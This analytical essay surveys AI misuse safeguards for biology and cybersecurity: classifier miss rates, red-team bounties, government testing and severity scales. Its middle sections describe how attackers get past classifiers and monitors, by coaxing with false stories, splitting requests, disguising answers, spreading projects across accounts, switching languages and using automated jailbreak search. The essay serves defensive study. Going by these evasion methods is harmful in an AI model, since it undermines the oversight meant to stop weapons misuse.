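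The later system cards leave the question open. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has sections on how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests and resist attack, but no such sections for biology. The company judges that, with its protections in place, the risk of a catastrophe involving known chemical or biological weapons is low but not negligible. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for the next version. Its discussion of biology covers how much the model helps experts but gives no miss rate for the classifier. Anthropic has published miss rates before, for its first constitutional classifiers and for the technique from the Amazon report.

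This may be partly because misses are much harder to measure than false alarms. In the example with 10 million exchanges, five harmful ones pass unflagged. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges chosen at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of the five. A company therefore has to estimate its miss rate from test prompts, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the prompts resemble what real attackers send.

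Complaints are also lopsided, because a student who can't get an answer about giraffes will say so in public, while a person who obtains a dangerous answer has every reason to keep quiet. A company that adjusted its classifiers mainly in response to complaints would tend to loosen them over time and might not notice if it had gone too far. This is a good reason to publish the false-alarm rate and the miss rate together, or at least to let outside testers check the miss rate.

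### What a wrongly blocked user can do

Users can report harmless questions that still trigger the classifier, and these reports can show its developers which uses the rules fail to cover. Anthropic asked for further feedback when it announced the August update. Someone who loses an account over legitimate work can appeal to the company, and explaining the work may help because it gives the reviewer information that wasn't in the flagged text.

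Scientists whose work falls within the blocked areas can apply for trusted access. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The programme is meant for life-science professionals, so a student whose virology homework triggers the classifier will usually get only the weaker model's answer.

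## The kinds of evasion and what defenders did about them

Some people who want a blocked answer try to get past the safeguards instead of applying for access. Their attempts differ mainly in which part of the safeguards they target, and that largely determines what resources the attacker needs and how the developer can respond.

### Pressure on the model's refusals

The simplest way to evade safeguards is to persuade the main model to comply, for instance by giving a false reason for the request. Anyone who can write can try this. Developers respond with more refusal training, but for the most dangerous subjects they rely mainly on classifiers.

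Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and published screenshots of answers on sensitive topics. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that nearly all language models have long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their refusals, and that doing so leaves the separate classifiers running. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its point about the classifiers is correct even if its account of the answers is not. However, the classifiers are not fully independent of what the model is told, because an exchange classifier also reads any false story used to coax the model, and that story can lower the score it assigns.

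### Splitting a request and disguising an answer

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported two further weaknesses in Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer, harmless-looking text and have the model put it back together. This makes the request harder for an input classifier to recognise, because it doesn't appear in one piece. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, which makes the answer harder to recognise for an output classifier that cannot see the prompt.

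Both methods take more skill than a false story, and they make the main model's task harder, so its answers tend to get worse. Anthropic's main remedy was the exchange classifier, which can use the prompt to interpret a disguised answer. It also helps against splitting because the model often reassembles the request as it answers, giving the classifier a second chance to catch it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest training the main model to resist requests to disguise its answers.

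### What evasion costs in capability

The extra work can make the model much less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined splitting with disguise.

The questions have four options, so pure guessing would score about 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, then

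score = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), which gives k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this rough measure, Opus 4 scored about 66% without an attack, 10% under the more damaging attack and 32% under the other. A drop this large is an obstacle, especially for novices, who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

Researchers call this loss a jailbreak tax. The loss gives defenders only partial protection, because an attacker can try several jailbreaks and keep the one that degrades the model least. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports that the loss varies widely and that the best jailbreaks degrade the model little or not at all.

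The loss also shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, on five Claude models and five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every benchmark.

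A small loss can matter in a long project. Suppose ten answers all have to be right, and the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time. A 7.7% loss lowers that rate to about 83%. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right falls from about 35% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that require reasoning than on those that mostly require recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate the loss in real use, where the model has to write a whole plan.

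Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, nevertheless recommend that developers not rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. I think this is right, since the most capable models are also the most dangerous to jailbreak. But an attacker must also get past the classifier while preserving the model's ability, and most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current one.

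Anthropic takes the quality of the answers into account in its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale has four components: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If an expert has to pick out the few correct answers, the rating for the first component falls. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, however many tasks it works on.

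### Spreading a project over innocent-looking questions

A person can also evade a classifier without asking for anything forbidden. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLM Censorship* that someone with enough knowledge can assemble a forbidden result from permitted answers. Any safeguard that judges one conversation at a time may miss this, even if its classifier scores each question correctly.

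The main difficulty for the attacker is knowing which parts are needed and how they fit together. A novice lacks this knowledge, so the method is less worrying than a universal jailbreak that works for anyone. However, the method may be starting to require less expertise. In cybersecurity tests, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that a weaker model could do some of the planning (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026).

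Criminals have already used this approach. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the operation into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Developers therefore need monitors that look across conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an early test on biology and cybersecurity questions, found that such a monitor helped but attackers could often still evade it. Brown and colleagues built one that works in real time across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a score from 0 to 1. The system then turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adds the request to the nearest group of earlier ones. When the highest scores in a group add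 up to more than a set limit, a language model reads those requests together.

Suppose the ordinary monitor blocks a request at a score of 0.8, and the limit on a group's total score is 2. Six requests from six accounts, each scoring 0.4, would all pass the ordinary monitor, but their total of 2.4 would trigger a review.

In simulated traffic, this system caught divided cyberattacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage narrowed as the amount of harmless traffic grew, a serious limitation for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Biology might also be harder, because if thirty immunology students ask about the same assignment from thirty accounts, their questions will form the kind of group the system looks for.

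### Automated search

Attackers can also use software to search for a prompt that a classifier fails to flag. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reports an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues found that the main model kept almost all of its ability under these jailbreaks, so the jailbreak tax gives practically no protection.

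The search exposes the attacker because it triggers many flags before it succeeds. A burst of similar blocked prompts is much easier to recognise than the one prompt that gets through. Davies and colleagues conclude that developers need to monitor batches of requests as well as single exchanges.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's monitoring, some by hand and some automatically, and OpenAI used them to measure and strengthen the monitoring. OpenAI can also block the identifier of a user who clearly breaks the rules. On GPT-5, such a block applied to all future requests, and OpenAI told developers that it could not lift the block. This stops a search for jailbreaks on one account, but it is harsh on a virologist whom the system has misjudged.

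Blocked users may open new accounts, which OpenAI asks app makers to prevent. Monitoring across accounts can help too. Brown and colleagues had testers attack their monitor for two months. They found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts.

### Other languages, images and sound

Most safety training data are in English, so both the model's refusals and the classifiers can be less reliable in other languages. An attacker loses little by switching languages, unless the main model is also weak in the new language and gives worse answers. The gap in protection between English and other languages was once very large. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which translating harmful English prompts into languages with little training data made them far more likely to get past a widely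 used model's safeguards.

Recent results for refusals are more mixed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards are only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks is the weakest area. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* and found that 22 were less safe in English than in languages with little training data. Sixteen of the 22 were versions or settings of Grok, so this is weak evidence that models in general are less safe in English.

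Classifiers often miss harmful prompts in languages other than English, and claims of broad coverage can be misleading. Qwen3Guard reportedly covers 119 languages, but *SingGuard* reports that one version of it has an F1 of 84.1% on English prompts translated into other languages and only 52.0% on toxic prompts collected in many languages. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 79% on the second test for a guard of the same family and size, so the setting seems to matter a good deal.

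Zhao and colleagues also built a test from AI regulations in 13 language settings. The largest Qwen3Guard caught 44% of plainly worded violations but only 4% of subtler ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of the plain violations and 72% of the subtler ones, but it was given the relevant rule each time. One of the settings is English, and most of the guards had never been trained on these rules, so language probably explains only part of the drop.

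The most direct remedy is to train on more languages. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on three versions of the same data and tested it in 11 languages.

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 97.2% | 10.6% |
| Plain translations into ten more languages | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Translations checked for meaning and effect | 99.7% | 97.3% |

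Plain translation accounted for all of the improvement in recall. Checking the translations raised precision, meaning fewer false alarms, but slightly lowered recall. The detector also worked on languages it had not been trained on. When Jiang and colleagues left one language out of training at a time, the average F1 on the omitted language was 97.1%, and the lowest was 87.7%, for Burmese. The published recall figures suggest there were only about 30 jailbreaks per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

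Developers also need to test classifiers in each language because, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out, English scores cannot show that a classifier separates harmful from harmless text the same way in other languages. HaloGuard's developers test each version on about 29,000 exchanges in 17 languages. If a version misses less harmful text in English but raises more false alarms in the other languages, they change the mix of training data.

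A text-only guard can miss harm that is clear only when a picture and its caption are read together. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) tries to solve this by judging both at once. A guard that reads automatic transcripts of speech can miss harm when a transcription error removes the important word. *AudioGuard* (2026) reports that training on imperfect transcripts helps, and it uses a separate detector for harm in the sound itself. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained single guards that handle text, images, video and audio. A guard that covers more media leaves attackers fewer ways around it, but its developers need good examples of dangerous material in every medium.

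### The theoretical limits of filtering

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can be perfect. They start from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. A filter that had to judge all the code a model might write would face this problem. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers.

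They therefore prove a second result for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer and that the filter has no information about which transformations the user can undo. They also count a text as forbidden if the user could turn it back into a forbidden one. Under these assumptions, the filter has to allow everything or block everything.

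These assumptions are so strong that they make even a bread recipe suspect, because some transformation would turn it into something dangerous. But a transformation made specially for that recipe would already have to contain the dangerous information, so a person who had it would not need the model. A practical disguise has to be short enough to explain and simple enough for the model to apply without mistakes.

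*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concludes that external filters cannot guarantee safety. It proves that for some models, no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot read its internals. It also proves that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it uses more computation than the model. The proofs rely on assumptions from cryptography, mainly that some puzzles take a fixed amount of computation to solve and have no shortcut.

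The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic, since companies use small classifiers to save money. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger Claude models could follow disguises that the smallest could not. But a classifier can sometimes block a disguise without understanding it, by learning to recognise attempts to set one up.

Ball and colleagues prove their result about prompts with a specially constructed model, and they grant that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but not evidence that Claude or GPT behaves like the constructed model. The theorem about prompts also does not cover activation probes, which read the model's internals,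 though probes may still be insecure.

A worst-case theorem establishes that some evasion exists, but not how long a person would need to find one, whether the company would close the account first, or whether the answers would still be useful. Virus scanners face a similar theoretical limit and miss some malicious programs, but are still worth running. Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat filtering as a security problem and to add access controls and user monitoring, instead of giving up on filtering or expecting a better classifier to solve the problem.

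## How classifiers are tested, and what testers found

Developers estimate how hard a jailbreak is to find by red-teaming, which means authorising people to attack a safeguard and recording how far they get. Anthropic has published the most detailed results for classifiers, and its tests have followed roughly the same protocol since 2025.

### Questions, testers and a rubric

The company writes a short list of prohibited questions, and testers try to find a single jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all of them. The first published test had ten questions, and later ones had eight. A list this short only samples the subject, but it helps distinguish a universal jailbreak from one that works on a single question.

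For the first test, Sharma and colleagues chose questions that dealt with prohibited subjects but had answers that were not themselves hazardous. They recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses). Payment for a jailbreak rose with the number of questions it got the model to answer, up to $15,000.

To grade the answers, the team first put each question to an unguarded, "helpful-only" model. A language model turned its answers into a rubric of the main points they usually contained, and another language model checked each tester's answer against that rubric. For the harmless question of how vaccines work, a rubric might list twelve points, including antigens, antibodies and memory cells. If the unguarded model covered ten of them on average, an answer that covered five would reach half its score, which is the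 usual threshold for success.

A rubric measures how much an answer covers, not how much it would help a novice. A long, rambling answer can score points for material that a reader could not use. The threshold also affects what testers look for. The first test paid them as soon as an answer reached half the unguarded model's score, so they had little reason to improve it further. Later programmes paid extra for answers that reached 75%.

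Testers got help that a real attacker would lack. Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. A real attacker would have to act on an answer to learn whether it was correct.

### The prototype test of 2025

Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people. They counted 183 testers as active, meaning those who sent at least 15 prompts and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The team estimated from usage logs, corrected with self-reported hours, that testers worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the cautious end of that range, though people may overstate their own hours.

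The testers submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester got answers to more than six across all of their reports. One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

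The team also replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against the helpful-only model, 14% against a model with refusal training, 2% after the team added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Refusals stopped about an eighth of the attacks that worked against the helpful-only model, and the classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. The 16% figure is low, probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so that even the helpful-only model did not give the prohibited answer.

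Success also depended on the question. Only four reports contained an adequate answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. A company could make its classifiers look stronger or weaker by choosing different questions, so Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

To illustrate what partial success would mean for a long project, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. In the simplest case, where partial information is useless and each step allows one attempt, the chance of completing ten steps is

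0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

This depends on the steps being independent and equally hard. An attacker who could try each step again would do much better.

The larger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. No company could offer that to the public, so the test showed only that classifiers could be very hard to break if over-blocking didn't matter.

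### A week open to the public

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of its classifier system with far fewer false positives. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, working for about 3,700 hours in total over more than 300,000 exchanges.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the contest, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged only the team's jailbreak to be universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adjust the method for some other questions. The other two participants got every question answered, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

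It is tempting to conclude that the practical system was weaker than the prototype, since one broke and the other did not. The counts are too small to show this. Suppose that the prototype was exactly as easy to break as the public version, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. In 4,720 hours, testers would then find about 1.3 on average, and the chance of finding none would be

e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 0.28

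The two tests also used different questions, graders and prizes.

The public test also had grading problems. Anthropic used Claude as the grader, and Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Regrading would have changed 0.26% of all results. Conditions otherwise favoured the attackers, who could check each answer with the grader immediately. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers against a new jailbreak.

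### Four systems compared

By January 2026, Anthropic had run bounties on four designs: the rebuilt pair of input and output classifiers, the exchange classifier, the cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the production system with its activation probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail. Because some systems received much more testing than others, they divided each count by the number of queries.

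With so few discoveries, chance could account for much of the difference between systems. The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur. If the expected number of events is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

A 95% interval contains the values of λ that fit the observed count reasonably well. For the single vulnerability in the production system, the upper limit is the value at which one event or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

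e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 5.6

Dividing by 198,000 queries gives about 28 vulnerabilities per million. The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
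| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The measured rate for the production system is less than a third of the rate for the separate classifiers, but their intervals overlap from 10 to 28. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. The production system received about 22% of the queries sent to the two systems. If both were equally easy to break, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have a 22% chance of being found there, and the chance of finding at most one there would be about 15%, which makes the result weak evidence of an improvement.

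The evidence that the newer designs are better *as a group* is somewhat stronger. Together, the three later systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation gives about a 4.5% chance of a result at least this good if nothing had improved. But this grouping was chosen after the results were known, so the figure is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

These calculations also treat every query as a separate chance to find a weakness, but a tester may send thousands of prompts while refining one idea. On the production system, testers averaged about 114 queries an hour, which suggests that some were using software. If testers send more queries to make the same discoveries, the rate falls even though the classifier is no stronger. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions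 with their rubrics. The higher reward and the sample questions probably made testing more effective, so the rates may understate how good the later systems are.

The time it took to find jailbreaks is even harder to compare. Four jailbreaks of the separate classifiers got answers to every question at half detail, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. For the cascade, serious vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average. The only one found in the production system took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it did not get answers to all eight questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest *minimum* time for any of the four systems. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems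 are equally strong.

In the bounty, no single jailbreak of the cascade drew answers to every question in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore measured what its participants could find, which was less than better-equipped people could find.

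### Standing bounties and automated testers

Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes rewards of up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, with smaller payments for narrower ones so that people keep taking part. On average, more than 100 testers had been active each month since May 2025. They sign a confidentiality agreement and may attack the classifiers only with eight harmful biology questions that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic can monitor their attempts and train on them. It also runs a dedicated bounty before most of the significant changes it makes to the classifiers.

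By February 2026, bounty participants and outside testers had privately found several universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic knew of none circulating publicly. The company acknowledges that its searches of criminal forums may have missed some. It also argues that the bounty discourages secret sales because a buyer could report the jailbreak and collect the reward, so sellers would need buyers they could trust not to report it.

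Skilled people weigh a bounty's reward against other uses of their time. Anthropic paid out $95,000 during the 2025 prototype test, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. A few participants earned much more, and many presumably earned nothing. Experts with better-paid work may have stayed away, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a bounty in which participants find little.

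In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human submissions to bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of production classifiers, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

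The result is striking even though Anthropic has published few details. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because the questions repeat and the classifier generations probably share weaknesses. Anthropic compared the best result on each question separately, so readers cannot tell whether the software found one jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The company also has not reported how much the search cost, or whether the software could use information that bounty hunters did not have.

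Even so, a bounty that draws few or no successful attacks is now much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed in 2025. If software can beat months of human effort in two days, the best human submission is a poor estimate of what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. UK AISI had given some warning of this in February 2026, when it announced boundary point jailbreaking, the automated search described earlier.

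An outside attacker who ran such a search on an ordinary account would still risk a ban, because the search sets off many flags. Bounties and in-house searches don't measure that protection, because Anthropic lets them continue despite the flags. A fairer test of the whole defence would give attackers ordinary accounts and leave monitoring and enforcement on.

Automation also helps the defender, because a company that can test a classifier in two days can test every version before release and retrain it on what the search finds. Human testers may still be worth paying, since comparing the best scores does not show whether the software found the same weaknesses they did. A new kind of weakness found by a person may be valuable even if its score is lower.

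### Tests by governments and outside organisations

Government testers have had much better access than bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both agencies received early versions of the classifiers, models with and without safeguards, internal documents, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that one flaw. UK AISI reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

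This access makes government tests harsher than a real attack in some respects, since a criminal would not see the scores. It also helps testers find faults faster, which is the main purpose of the tests. Anthropic treats the two approaches as complementary, with bounties bringing many different ideas and specialist teams finding subtler weaknesses.

UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but this now takes longer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours between model generations, or about 40-fold. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads a red team at the institute, reported a similar increase for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes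 for other harmful content.

More capable models are not automatically better protected. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The institute, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, says the differences usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. This fits the gap between biology and other subjects, because companies have concentrated their strongest classifiers on biology.

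The five hours that a practised team needed to succeed are not directly comparable to the 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's production system, which is a total for all testers, including those who found nothing. The closest equivalents in the bounties are the 27 to 100 hours that successful testers reported, though those testers usually had less experience and less information.

Newer government results mainly concern cybersecurity. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies and his team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total,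 and by June nobody had found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was describing its own product, and its account does not cover biology.

In a July 2026 comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but an attacker could break those on xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the difference in cost as a hundredfold gap.

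Cost is a useful measure because it accounts for automation. Sending a million cheap prompts can cost an attacker as much as a week's labor writing ten good ones. If testers fail to break a model, however, they can establish only a minimum cost. Because attackers can choose which model to use, the cheapest break among models of similar ability matters more to public safety than the most expensive one.

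### Grading a jailbreak

Testers and companies also need to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's three grades (minor, narrow harmful and universal) are easy to understand but leave room for argument. When a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 in June 2026, as SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic disputed that the answers showed a serious failure. The same month, the US government restricted the model over a technique that the company considered minor. The security industry has a shared scoring system for ordinary software flaws but none for jailbreaks, so developers have no common rule for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have none for when to intervene.

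Anthropic has therefore drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four components are capability gain (the advantage over existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 without further scoring. Reviewers cannot lower the resulting level, but they can raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another one.

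The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it is used. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would get level 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this rule, the Amazon researchers' technique would probably also have been rated informational, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws. A shared scale would not have settled whether weaker models could, but both sides would have known to check.

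Adding the scores means that a jailbreak that gives a small advantage can get a high level because it is broad, easy to use and widely known, while one that gives expert help may score lower because few people know about it. That makes sense for deciding what to repair today, but the score of a secret technique would have to change if it became public, which can happen suddenly.

The draft would need more work before anyone could use it for biology. Testers can measure capability gain in hacking by running other tools on the same software. The equivalent in biology would be testing whether an answer helps someone make a weapon, which nobody can safely do from start to finish. Reviewers would have to rely on expert judgement and harmless tasks that need similar skills.

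### Proposals for a common standard

A severity scale describes one jailbreak. Comparing the safeguards of two companies requires them to report the same things, and at present each chooses its own questions, testers and thresholds. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations:

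1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard form how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
4. Specify in advance how safeguards will become stricter as a model's biological uplift grows.
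5. Explain how new findings lead to a fresh assessment.
6. Give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever those researchers face looser restrictions.

The first recommendation would fill the gap left by Anthropic's August 2026 update, which came with a large drop in biology fallbacks but no miss rate. The second would help readers judge bounty results, because a jailbreak that ruins the model's answers is much less dangerous than one that preserves their quality. Such reports would also need to state how many queries and hours the testing took, who did it and with what tools. Without these details, a result such as one vulnerability in 198,000 queries cannot be compared with another company's.

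FAR.AI proposes a more prescriptive approach, a Minimal Standard for Safeguards made up entirely of defences that some leading developers already use. A company could meet it without inventing anything, which makes it harder to object that the requirements are unrealistic. But installing a defence does not guarantee that it works well, so the standard would still need tests of the kind that GovAI wants companies to report.

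Biological evaluations measure several different things. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of an underlying model, of a complete system, of its safeguards, and of how access to AI changes what people can do. If excellent classifiers guard a model with extensive virology knowledge, a low score for the complete system is weak evidence about the model itself. The group is developing ways to report such results so that organisations in different countries can compare them.

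GovAI acknowledges that its recommendations do not yet cover everything that protects a model. Most current evaluations test the safeguards on the model but not access controls or monitoring after release. GovAI sketches a way to combine results for all three into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker.

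## The layers that guard biology

In biology, developers already combine model safeguards with access controls and monitoring after release, because a classifier cannot detect what someone plans to do with an answer.

### Why biology is hard to police

Much of biology is dual use, as live vaccines and the snake-venom drug captopril show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds the example of a highly lethal toxin that several states pursued as a weapon and doctors now use in tiny doses against migraine. A drug developer and a weapon-maker could ask many of the same questions about it.

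Asking users about their purpose doesn't help much. People who know that companies screen for misuse can give a plausible medical reason, so Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. Other users may not know the real purpose of their work. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science and would have honestly said so if a chatbot had asked.

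Other weapons are dual use too, but Anthropic concentrates on biological and chemical ones because knowledge can speed up their development more. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the harder problem is getting the materials. Anthropic gives priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic. A catastrophe with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give defenders a chance to notice. The material barriers in biology have also been falling, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points to cheaper supplies and widely available laboratory equipment.

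Since developers cannot see intent, they sort content by what it would enable someone to do. OpenAI's July 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, uses three categories, which the biosecurity consultant Teran compares to a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Red covers weapons help that has almost no legitimate use. Green covers general explanations, such as how vaccines work. Yellow covers practical help with biological agents that can reproduce themselves, even when the aim is a vaccine or a drug. The model usually answers yellow requests only in general terms, because someone else could use the details to cause harm.

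### The person the safeguards are meant to stop

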